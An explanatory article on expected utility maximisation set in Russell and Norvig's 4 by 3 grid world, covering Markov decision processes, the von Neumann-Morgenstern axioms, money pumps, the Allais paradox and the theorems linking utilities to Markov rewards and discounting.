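# Expected utility maximisation in grid worlds with unreliable actions and other agents

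## The grid world as a decision problem

A grid world is a small board of cells on which an artificial agent moves one step at a time, towards some outcomes and away from others. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in the *Introduction* to their textbook on decision making, define an agent as an entity that acts based on observations of its environment, such as a robot, a person or a piece of software. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses its actions using a number for how good each possible outcome is. For each action, it multiplies these numbers by the outcomes' probabilities and adds the results, then takes the action with the highest total.

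A reader can check every step of that calculation by hand on a board of a dozen cells. Even a board this small can include moves that don't go as intended and mistakes that no later move can undo, which are a large part of what makes bigger decisions difficult.

### The board and its rules

Russell and Norvig describe a grid that lecturers and programmers have reused many times in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has four columns and three rows. Each cell is identified by its column number and then its row number, counting from the bottom left.

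| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | goal, +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | pit, −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

The agent begins at (1,1) and cannot enter the wall at (2,2). The goal at (4,3) gives a reward of +1, the pit at (4,2) gives −1, and entering either one ends the run. Every other cell gives −0.04 each time the agent enters it. The start counts as the first cell entered, and a bump against a wall counts as entering the same cell again. The agent therefore gets a higher total by reaching the goal sooner, with 0.80 for five moves and 0.60 for ten.

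An action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.8, 90 degrees to the left of it with probability 0.1, and 90 degrees to the right of it with probability 0.1. If the move would take the agent into the wall or off the edge of the board, the agent stays where it is.

### States, actions, lotteries and policies

A *state* is a full description of the board at one moment, including anything that affects what can happen next. Here only the agent's cell varies, so there are eleven states. The *actions* are Up, Down, Left and Right. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the agent arrives in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

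Suppose the agent starts at (1,1) and chooses Up. It moves to (1,2) with probability 0.8, slides right to (2,1) with probability 0.1, or hits the left edge and stays at (1,1) with probability 0.1. If it reaches (1,2) and then chooses Right, it hits the inner wall and stays put with probability 0.8, or moves up or down with probability 0.1 each. Hahsler's *MDP*, a version of the board written in the programming language R, computes these probabilities for every state and action.

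These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is the Markov property, named after the mathematician Andrey Markov. It restricts the model less than it may seem to, because the designer decides what the state includes. *Making Complex Decisions*, an aimacode notebook that accompanies the textbook, points out that redefining the state can often restore the property where it fails. If, for example, the goal opened only to an agent that had already picked up a key at (4,1), the agent's cell alone would no longer determine what happens at (4,3), but the cell and whether the agent holds the key together would. Adding the key to the state increases the number of states from 11 to as many as 22.

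A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and it is the outcome the agent cares about. Because moves can slip, the agent chooses a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes, rather than a particular trajectory. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process* if the Markov property holds.

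Russell and Norvig subtract 0.04 for the start cell, whereas Hahsler subtracts it for each move and nothing for the start. The expected total from the start under the best policy is therefore 0.705 in the textbook and about 0.745 in Hahsler's code. The difference does not affect which policy is best, because every run that begins outside the goal and the pit gains the same 0.04 under Hahsler's convention.

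### Why a list of moves is not enough

On a board without slips, the agent could follow a fixed plan: Up, Up, Right, Right, Right. With slips, all five moves work as intended with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.32768. The agent can also reach the goal by accident. If both Ups slip to the right, it moves along the bottom row to (3,1). If the next two Rights then slip upwards, it reaches (3,3), and the last Right can take it to the goal. This sequence has probability 0.1⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00008. Russell and Norvig add the two figures and get 0.32776, so the plan fails about two times in three.

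The five-move plan can leave the agent in any cell. Gao (2021) conjectured this in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, which print the same board upside down, and multiplying out the five moves confirms it. The table gives the probability of each final position.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 0.328 (goal) |
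| Row 2 | 0.181 | wall | 0.044 | 0.014 (pit) |
| Row 1 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.087 |

The probability of 0.181 at (1,2) comes mostly from runs in which a single Up failed. The agent is then one cell short of the top row when the plan switches to Right, and it spends the remaining moves pushing against the inner wall. One more Up would correct this, but the plan doesn't include it.

A policy already covers such accidents. If its entry for (1,2) is Up, an agent that falls short keeps trying Up until it succeeds. The policy also specifies an action for (4,1), where the fixed plan leaves the agent pressing into a corner directly below the pit. This is why Russell and Norvig require a solution to specify an action for every state the agent might reach, however unlikely. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans of five moves, but with four actions in each of nine cells there are 4⁹ = 262,144 policies, not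 counting those that choose at random. A later section explains how to find the best one without trying them all.

### The expected utility rule

To compare policies, plans or single actions, the agent needs a way to compare the lotteries they produce. Write U(o) for the *utility* of an outcome o, which on this board is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. The agent should choose the option a for which the following sum over all outcomes is largest:

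EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose an agent must commit to one of two fixed plans, and the run stops after the fifth move whether or not the agent has reached the goal. One plan is the route already described, up the left side and along the top. The other is Right, Right, Up, Up, Right, which passes along the bottom and then up the third column, beside the pit. Without slips, each plan reaches the goal in five moves and earns 0.80, so the agent is indifferent between them. When actions can slip, the plans are different lotteries over outcomes.

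| Outcome | Utility | Up first | Right first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal on the fifth move | 0.80 | 0.32776 | 0.32776 |
| Pit on the fourth move | −1.16 | 0.00160 | 0.10240 |
| Pit on the fifth move | −1.20 | 0.01240 | 0.05720 |
| Still on the board | −0.24 | 0.65824 | 0.51264 |
| **Expected utility** | | **0.087** | **−0.048** |

The two plans have exactly the same chance of reaching the goal, but the chance of ending in the pit is 0.014 for the plan that goes up first and 0.160 for the plan that goes right first. This gap accounts for the whole difference in expected utility. An agent that considered only the chance of reaching the goal would be indifferent between the plans.

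In this example, ranking the outcomes is enough to choose a plan. The plan that goes right first is no more likely to reach the goal, and some failures that would otherwise be harmless end in the pit, so anyone who ranks the pit last will reject it. A ranking is not enough at (3,2), where the pit is immediately to the right. Up leads to (3,3), next to the goal, with probability 0.8, but into the pit with probability 0.1. Left runs into the wall, so the agent usually stays where it is and sometimes drifts up or down, but it cannot fall into the pit. The better choice depends on how much worse the pit is than a delay, which a ranking does not specify.

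Poole and Mackworth describe a similar choice in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, between an action that usually works but is occasionally disastrous and one that mostly gives a mediocre result. They conclude that a goal alone is not adequate under uncertainty, because the agent's designer has to specify trade-offs between outcomes. Utilities express those trade-offs as numbers.

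### Where the parts came from

This grid world problem draws on three lines of work from the 1940s and 1950s. The rule for comparing lotteries comes from economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, and Tamer Başar, interviewed in *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control*, says its publication is generally acknowledged as the start of game theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, which the next section covers, gives conditions under which an agent's preferences between lotteries fit the formula above.

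Deciding state by state is part of dynamic programming, the method Richard Bellman developed for decisions in many stages. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) proposes a prescription that fixes each decision "in terms of the current state of the system", as an alternative to the obvious procedure of listing every possible sequence of decisions and comparing the results. The list soon becomes too long to be practical, and he considers this procedure "virtually impossible" when outcomes are random. He uses the word "policy" both for the prescription and for a sequence of decisions, though the word has since lost the second sense. He also notes that when outcomes are random, maximising the return itself no longer makes sense, so one has to agree on some average of it to maximise.

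The method works because of Bellman's principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision and its result, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be the best ones for the state the agent is now in. Suppose the best policy begins with Up and the agent slips to (2,1). The rest of that policy must then be the best way to continue from (2,1), regardless of how the agent got there.

The name came a little later, from Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), which considers a factory machine that may turn out defective items or break down. The state records how many items the machine has produced since each possible source of trouble was last inspected. At each stage the operator can keep producing, inspect, repair or replace, and aims to minimise expected cost. This problem has the same form as the grid problem, with these counts in place of the agent's position.

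Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, had already described a version with several decision makers, in which the next state depends on the actions of more than one player. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe his model as the first general dynamic model of a game. Computer scientists often call it a Markov game, and a Markov decision process is the special case with one player.

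### Slips, hidden states and other agents

An agent can be unsure of the outcome of its action for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray organise their textbook around the distinction between these reasons.

Because actions can slip, the agent is uncertain about the effect of each move. It knows its position and the transition probabilities, which fully describe this uncertainty.

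When the state is hidden, the agent does not know what situation it is in. Russell and Norvig give an example in which the agent on their board no longer knows its position but has a sensor that counts the adjacent walls. The count is 1 in the third column and 2 in the other six cells where a run can continue. A reading of 2 therefore fits both the start, where Up is a sensible move, and (4,1), where Up leads straight into the pit. An agent that cannot identify its cell cannot use a rule that maps cells to actions. It has to keep a probability for each cell it might occupy and use those probabilities to choose its actions, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

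The behaviour of other agents is another source of uncertainty. In the collision-avoidance systems that Kochenderfer and his co-authors describe, the designer doesn't know how quickly the pilots will respond to an alert or how the other aircraft will behave. On the grid, a second robot might be standing in (3,3) when the first one needs to pass. If the second robot moves at random with known probabilities, the designer can include its position in the state and its movements in the transition probabilities, and the problem remains a Markov decision process. If it chooses its moves in response to the first robot's policy, the probabilities of its moves are not fixed.

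The fourth source of uncertainty in the textbook's list is the model itself. For example, the agent may not know that the chance of a slip is 0.2 and may have to learn it from experience. In Russell and Norvig's first version of the 4 by 3 board, the agent knows the odds, always knows which cell it is in, and is alone, so slips are the only source of uncertainty.

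## From a goal to a utility function

A designer might tell the agent on this board to reach the goal, avoid the pit, and not dawdle. This is enough to rank the ways a run can end, but as the choice at (3,2) showed, an agent whose moves can slip also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to work this out from the agent's choices between lotteries, and which conditions its preferences must meet for this to work.

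### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose a run has only three possible outcomes: the agent reaches the goal early, reaches it late, or falls into the pit. The instruction ranks them in that order, from best to worst. We write A ≻ B if the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B if it is indifferent between them, and A ⪰ B if it considers A at least as good as B.

Any numbers in the right order represent the ranking, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 1 and 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such numbers exist for a finite set of options exactly when the agent can compare every pair and its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. These numbers are called *ordinal* utilities because only their order matters. If every move works as intended, the agent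 needs only ordinal utilities, because each route has one known outcome and the agent takes the route with the best one.

Suppose the agent comes to a junction. The safe route always leads to late arrival. The risky route leads to early arrival with probability 0.9 and to the pit with probability 0.1. We assign early arrival a utility of 1 and the pit a utility of 0, and we try two values for late arrival.

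| | Late = 0.8 | Late = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the safe route | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Expected utility of the risky route | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Choice | risky | safe |

Both columns rank the outcomes the same way, but they lead the agent to opposite choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an everyday example with a 60 per cent chance of rain. A walker who assigns utilities of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to carrying one and 0 to getting wet should take the umbrella. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the walker should leave it at home.

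### Finding the number for late arrival

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring the distance between outcomes with a lottery. The designer chooses between late arrival for certain and a lottery that gives early arrival with probability p and the pit otherwise. The designer takes the lottery at p = 1 and late arrival at p = 0. Poole and Mackworth, in *Preferences and Utility*, prove that the preference switches at a single value of p in between if the designer has complete and transitive preferences and always prefers a larger chance of the better outcome.

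Repeatedly halving the range of possible probabilities narrows down the flip point. If the designer refuses the lottery at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 but accepts it at 0.9375, the point lies between 0.875 and 0.9375. The flip point, where the designer is indifferent, is the utility of late arrival on a scale where the pit is 0 and early arrival is 1. The risky route has a 0.9 chance of early arrival, so a designer whose flip point is 0.8 accepts it and one whose flip point is 0.95 refuses it.

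The scale is arbitrary. With Russell and Norvig's rewards, reaching the goal in five moves is worth 0.80, reaching it in ten is worth 0.60, and falling into the pit on the fifth move is worth −1.20. If these are the early, late and pit outcomes, late arrival is (0.60 + 1.20) / (0.80 + 1.20) = 0.9 of the way from the pit to early arrival, so an agent with these rewards is indifferent at the junction. It would choose the safe route if that took nine moves, which would be worth 0.64 (0.92 of the way up), and gamble if it took eleven, which would be worth 0.56 (0.88 of the way up).

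To convert from the 0-to-1 scale to these rewards, multiply by 2 and subtract 1.2. Such a change never affects a choice, because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1:

Σ p × (a × u + b) = a × Σ p × u + b

Multiplying every utility by a positive factor a and adding a constant b does the same to every expected utility, so their order stays the same. Other changes that preserve the ranking of outcomes can alter a choice. For example, squaring the utilities leaves 1 and 0 unchanged but lowers 0.94 to 0.8836, so an agent that would have refused the risky route now takes it. The constant also has to be added only once per run, because a bonus at every step would favour longer runs.

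The minus sign on the pit's utility therefore has no meaning of its own, because adding a large enough constant to every utility removes the sign. We also cannot compare the utilities of two agents without further assumptions. If two designers both assign late arrival a utility of 0.9, a delay may still matter far more to one than to the other.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The indifference method assumes that the agent compares lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this rule from four axioms about preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states the axioms for lotteries over an agent's histories, which correspond to trajectories on the board. Below, A, B and C are lotteries, and pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

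*Completeness* requires that A ⪰ B or B ⪰ A, or both. At the junction, the agent must prefer the safe route, prefer the risky route, or be indifferent between them.

*Transitivity* requires that if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C. An agent that prefers early arrival to late arrival, and late arrival to the pit, must prefer early arrival to the pit.

*Independence* requires that A ⪰ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ⪰ pB + (1−p)C, whenever 0 < p < 1. Suppose a door before the junction jams with probability 0.3, which ends the run. If the agent would prefer the safe route at the junction, then before trying the door it must also prefer the plan to take it. The door is equally likely to jam under either plan, so the risk of jamming is no reason to favour one over the other.

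*Continuity* requires that if A ⪰ B ⪰ C, some probability p makes the agent indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C. For early arrival, late arrival and the pit, p is the flip point in the designer's answers.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to multiplication by a positive factor and addition of a constant.

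An example shows why the axioms lead to a weighted sum. Suppose late arrival has utility 0.9, and a lottery gives a 0.5 chance of early arrival, a 0.3 chance of late arrival and a 0.2 chance of the pit. By continuity, late arrival is as good as a gamble with a 0.9 chance of early arrival and a 0.1 chance of the pit. By independence, the agent can replace late arrival with that gamble without making the lottery better or worse. This gives a 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.77 chance of early arrival and a 0.23 chance of the pit, and 0.77 is the expected utility of the original lottery. Any other lottery over these outcomes can be reduced in the same way, and the agent prefers the lottery whose reduced form has the larger chance of early arrival. Poole and Mackworth prove the theorem this way, but use six axioms because they list separately that a larger chance of the better outcome is preferable and that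 only the final probabilities matter in a lottery over lotteries.

The theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every such mixture, including many that no route on the board could produce. These preferences must match those of an agent that calculates expected utilities, but the agent need not calculate anything itself. A later section covers whether real agents satisfy the axioms.

Another argument for expected utility does not use the axioms. If an agent repeats the same gamble many times and the results are independent, its average utility per run will almost certainly be close to the expected utility. This gives a program that plays the same board thousands of times a good reason to maximise expected utility. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the argument is much weaker for decisions an agent makes only once or a few times. The axioms apply to a single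 run as well.

### Never risking the pit

Suppose the designer wants the agent never to risk the pit, however small the chance. The agent then prefers late arrival to a lottery that gives early arrival with probability 0.999999 and the pit otherwise. If the chance of the pit is exactly zero, it prefers early arrival. It is not indifferent at any probability, so its preferences violate continuity. No number can serve as the utility of late arrival, because if early arrival has utility 1 and the pit has utility 0, that number would have to be below 1 but above every number in the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

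Such an agent can still satisfy the other three axioms. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that it then maximises expected utility in a wider sense, in which each outcome has a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent compares these lists *lexicographically*, as a dictionary orders words, so later entries matter only if all the earlier ones are equal. Hausner's theorem does not determine how long the list has to be.

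*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. Under its "Safety First" axiom, any lottery with some chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery without it. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0) and each safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility. With u = 1 for early arrival and u = 0.5 for late arrival, the routes from the junction compare as follows.

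| | Expected first entry | Expected second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risky route | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The agent takes the safe route because 0 is greater than −0.1. It would compare the second entries only if two routes had the same chance of ending in the pit.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to Markov decision processes by assuming that past events do not affect preferences over future ones. They prove that if the agent discounts later rewards, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state, as in ordinary Markov decision processes. This can fail if the designer instead sets a limit, such as a 5 per cent cap on the chance of the pit, and asks for the fastest policy within it. The best policy may then have to choose some actions at random, and it may depend on where the agent starts. The difference is that a cap violates independence as well as continuity,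 so state-by-state planning does not depend on continuity.

It is less clear whether anyone should want such preferences. *Decision Theory* observes that the many people who think they would never accept a small chance of death for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that preferences without continuity can be coherent but argues that the lower priority would almost never matter. It would matter only if two options had exactly the same probability of the worst outcome, and an agent should spend any spare computing time refining its estimates of that probability.

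This argument is weaker on a small board with known odds, where exact ties are common. On Russell and Norvig's board, the agent can go from the start to the goal with no chance of entering the pit if it pushes Left against the inner wall whenever it slips into (3,2) and never goes near (4,1). Several policies do this, so the second entry has to decide between them. Known odds also make the two-part utility less necessary. If every risky route carries at least a 0.001 chance of the pit, an agent whose utility for late arrival is above 0.999 will choose late arrival over all of them. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, and that objectives that can't be traded off may be less common in practice.

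### Money pumps

The usual defence of transitivity is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Suppose the board has a red, a green and a blue exit. The agent prefers red to green, green to blue, and blue to red, each strongly enough to make an extra move to switch. An agent heading for red switches to blue, then to green, then back to red. The three extra moves have reduced its total reward by 0.12, and it is heading for the same exit as before.

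An agent that knows the whole series in advance can avoid this. It can predict that it would accept the last switch, from green to red, so accepting the second would take it back to red, worse off than when it started. It prefers to stop at blue. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore changes the order of the offers. The agent is heading for red, and the first offer lets it keep red and end the series by making one extra move. If it declines, it can switch to green, and if it declines that too, it can switch to blue. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would choose blue over red, so at the second it would choose green over blue. The first offer is then a choice between green and red with an extra move. The agent chooses red and makes the extra move, although it could have reached red without it by declining every offer.

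Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. An agent might be indifferent between red and green, and between green and blue, but prefer blue to red. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic pump does not cover such cases. He adds that critics dispute both that cyclic preferences lead to exploitation and that exploitation shows irrationality. Gustafsson had already extended the pump to the other kinds of intransitivity in 2010, using lotteries in place of the original options.

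Completeness is more controversial. Suppose the quick route to the goal knocks over a vase and a slower route leaves it intact. The designer may have no view on which run is better, which differs from being indifferent. An indifferent designer would prefer the slower run as soon as it became one move shorter. If the designer still has no view after that change, their preferences are incomplete. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of an electrician who has never considered whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut, and who would still have no preference if singing came with a $100 bonus.

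Poole and Mackworth reply that an agent must act, and that by acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome to the other. This works if a preference is just a pattern of choices, but not if it is a judgement that one outcome is better, because an agent can choose without making that judgement. Many decision theorists accept the weaker requirement that any gaps in the agent's preferences can be filled without breaking the other axioms. Expected utility then still applies, but different ways of filling the gaps give different utility functions, and the agent's preferences do not determine which is right.

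Gustafsson argues for full completeness with another money pump. An agent on the slower route reaches a junction where it can switch to the quick one, and later a second junction where it can switch back by making an extra move. It has no preference between the quick run and either version of the slow one, so it may switch both times and end up with a worse run than the one it started on. A cautious agent declines the first switch, because switching might lead to something worse than its current run and cannot lead to anything it prefers. Gustafsson then constructs a longer sequence in which the same caution makes the agent accept a loss at the first step.

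The argument assumes that only the options still open to an agent should affect its choice. An agent can avoid the loss by remembering that it turned down the slow run and later refusing anything worse than that run. A designer could build such an agent by adding the rejected options to the state. Gustafsson considers this resolve irrational, but he needs more than the threat of exploitation to argue against it, because the agent isn't exploited. This matters in practice because some researchers deliberately train agents to lack certain preferences, as a later section describes.

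Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, do not settle the matter either. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that they constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. Even Gustafsson, who defends all four axioms, finds only what he calls almost a money pump for continuity.

### Choices that break independence

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of independence in 1953, using money prizes. *Decision Theory* gives a version with prizes of $2,500, $2,400 and nothing. This table replaces those prizes with early arrival, late arrival and the pit.

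| | Early | Late | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Plan C | 0 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Plan D | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C when offered the money versions. Risking a certain prize for a slightly larger one seems foolish, but if failure is likely anyway, an extra 0.01 chance of it hardly seems to matter. No utilities fit both choices. If early arrival has utility 1, the pit 0 and late arrival v, preferring A to B requires 0.34v > 0.33, and preferring D to C requires 0.34v < 0.33. The only difference between the pairs is that A and B share a 0.66 chance of late arrival, while C and D share a 0.66 chance of the pit. Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever the two options in a pair share.

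On a board, such preferences can lead an agent to abandon its plan. Suppose a trapdoor sends the agent to the pit with probability 0.66. If the agent gets past it, it can choose late arrival for certain or gamble on a 33/34 chance of early arrival and a 1/34 chance of the pit. Before the trapdoor, the agent prefers D, so it plans to gamble. After the trapdoor, an agent attracted by certainty switches to late arrival, which is now guaranteed if it chooses it. It might use one move beforehand to set up the gamble and another afterwards to cancel it. If it still prefers the gamble at that point, the conflict appears in the other pair, where the agent plans on A and later wants to gamble.

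An agent with these preferences can avoid the loss by sticking to its plan, and a program that carries out a fixed policy does this automatically. But the agent would choose a different action from the stored one on reaching that state. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of the best policy to be the best way to continue, so a planner that solves each state separately would select a different action. An agent that satisfies independence doesn't have this problem, because what might have happened at the trapdoor doesn't affect what it should do afterwards.

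Leonard Savage and Howard Raiffa concluded that the Allais choices are irrational. Lara Buchak considers them permissible and adds a parameter for the agent's attitude to risk, with expected utility as a special case. Others redescribe the outcomes. Falling into the pit after giving up a certain arrival may be worse than falling in when the pit was likely all along, and if the designer counts these as different outcomes, the choices no longer violate independence. Enough redescription can reconcile any behaviour with independence, so John Broome allows a distinction between outcomes only if it justifies preferring one to the other.

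### Attitudes to risk and the choice of values

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, utilities already include the agent's attitude to risk, so a designer who wants a cautious agent doesn't need to add a penalty for risk to its expected utility. For example, the utilities of arriving in five, ten and fifteen moves determine whether the agent prefers to arrive in ten moves for certain or to take a route with equal chances of arriving in five and in fifteen.

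| Utility by number of moves | 5 | 10 | 15 | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every delay costs the same | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | indifferent |
| Later delays cost more | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | ten moves |
| Earlier delays cost more | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | gamble |

The average arrival time is ten moves in every case, so the choice depends only on the shape of the utility function. Russell and Norvig's penalty of 0.04 per cell makes the function a straight line, so the agent is neutral about risks to its arrival time. If the curve falls more steeply as the delay grows, the agent is averse to such risks. Poole and Mackworth give an example with money, in which a risk-averse agent would pay $1,000 to remove a 0.03 per cent chance of losing $1 million, although the expected loss is only $300. The utility function already includes this aversion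 to risk, so a separate penalty for risk would count it twice.

A designer who sets the utility of late arrival at 0.95 may think delay hardly matters, or may mind it a lot but be very wary of gambling. The number alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and the agent behaves the same way in both. For this reason, *Why you must maximize expected utility* treats utilities as a record of the trade-offs an agent accepts, which need not match how good it thinks each outcome is.

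The axioms also don't determine which outcomes the agent should value. An agent that assigns utility 1 to falling into the pit and 0 to both early and late arrival can satisfy all four axioms, and it will choose the route most likely to end in the pit.

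## From utility over whole runs to a reward at each step

The utility theorem assigns one number to a whole trajectory, but an agent in a grid world receives a reward at every step. Adding up these rewards gives a utility for every trajectory. However, some preferences that satisfy all four axioms have utilities that can't be written as sums of single-step rewards.

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a reward the agent receives. Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, usually takes this *reward hypothesis* for granted.

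### Splitting a utility into steps

There is a trivial way to split any utility function into steps. Write h for the run so far, t for the next step, and h·t for the run with that step added. The reward for the step can then be the change in utility it causes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Bowling and colleagues point out that this reward depends on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a complete memory of the run. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of ten moves, and each could need its own reward. A *Markov reward*, the kind Russell and Norvig use, depends only on the latest step, meaning the cell, the move and perhaps the cell where the agent lands.

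One of the utility functions in the previous section cannot be reproduced by adding up rewards that depend only on the cell and the move chosen. It gives 0.80 for arriving in five moves, 0.70 for ten and 0.40 for fifteen, so each extra move lowers utility by an average of 0.02 between the fifth and the tenth, and by 0.06 between the tenth and the fifteenth. With summed rewards, waiting in a given cell would change the total by the same amount on the sixth move as on the twelfth.

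### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, which uses a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each possible step t. Let A and B be any two ways for the run to continue. In one lottery, the agent gets t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise gets B without the extra step. The other lottery swaps A and B. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two lotteries. In terms of utilities, this means that putting t in front of both continuations multiplies the difference between them by γ(t):

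u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

When γ(t) is 1, both probabilities are one half. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a run ends in the goal or the pit, and in one of the two cases the agent must first bump into a wall once. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to which case includes the bump. An agent that minds a delay before the goal but not before the pit violates the axiom. If γ is 0.9 for every step, the agent prefers the bump before the pit, because a delay reduces the weight of whatever follows it.

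The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here h is the rest of the run after t, and an empty run has utility 0. For the main step of the proof, let r(t) be the utility of a run that consists of t alone. Substituting h for A and the empty run for B in the earlier equation gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t) × u(h), which rearranges to the formula.

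On Russell and Norvig's board, γ is 1. In a five-move run, the goal is worth 1, and the value of the remaining run falls by 0.04 with each step back from the goal, to 0.80 at the start.

The preferences determine the rewards up to multiplication by a positive number. No constant can be added to the rewards, because the empty run has utility 0. The preferences also determine γ, so on this account the discount is part of the goal. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the rewards and γ from an agent's comparisons, using the same kind of halving search used to find the utility of late arrival.

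*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled" by this theorem. The theorem establishes which conditions the hypothesis needs, but it does not show that people's goals meet them. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor reject the hypothesis outright.

### Rewards with a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already reached a similar result from an axiom that is easier to judge. *Memorylessness* requires that an agent's preferences between continuations from a cell do not depend on how it reached that cell. They prove that each step then needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything afterwards. The formula is the same as before, except that the multiplier can be greater than 1. They call a decision problem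 with such rewards an affine-reward Markov decision process.

A plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom called *additivity*. It implies that if part of a run is fixed, the agent can ignore that part when choosing the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, additivity is equivalent to their fifth axiom with γ equal to 1.

Multipliers can represent the utilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. If every ordinary move has the same reward and the same multiplier m, each extra move before arrival lowers utility by m times as much as the one before. The second five-move delay lowers utility by three times as much as the first, so m⁵ = 3 and m is about 1.25. For the previous section's other agent, with utilities of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.40, the second delay lowers utility by one seventh as much as the first, so m⁵ = 1/7 and m is about 0.68,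 which is an ordinary discount. Bowling and colleagues require the multiplier to be at most 1, so their theorem covers only the second agent unless the state includes more than the cell.

Pitis (2019) argues in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that a rational agent's discount factor may depend on its state and action. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the high path 50, and the middle path 0. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that change level.

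With a single fixed discount, the utility of waiting one step on a path before jumping determines the reward for each step on that path, and therefore the utility of staying there for ever. When Pitis uses a discount of 0.9 and fits the rewards to the best policy, staying on the high path has a utility of −30 and staying on the middle path −20, although the high path should rank above the middle one. He proves that every fixed discount below 1 gets this order wrong, even though the original utilities satisfy all seven of his axioms. A discount that can differ between paths avoids this error.

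Pitis allows the multiplier to exceed 1 in places, as long as later rewards shrink in the long run. A multiplier of 1.25 on every ordinary cell of the 4 by 3 board would not meet this condition, because an agent could push Left in the first column forever and the utility of that run would have no limit.

A fixed discount may still be good enough for finding the best policy. Pitis proves that for any discount below 1, exactly one reward function gives the best policy and its action values correctly. However, that reward function can rank worse policies in the wrong order. This doesn't matter to an agent that finds the best policy, but it could mislead one that has to choose among worse policies.

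### Tasks that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, note that "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish between an agent that walks straight into the pit and one that never leaves the start. They therefore consider three fuller ways for a designer to specify a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies from better to worse, or ranking trajectories of a given length. Both kinds of ranking can leave some pairs uncompared.

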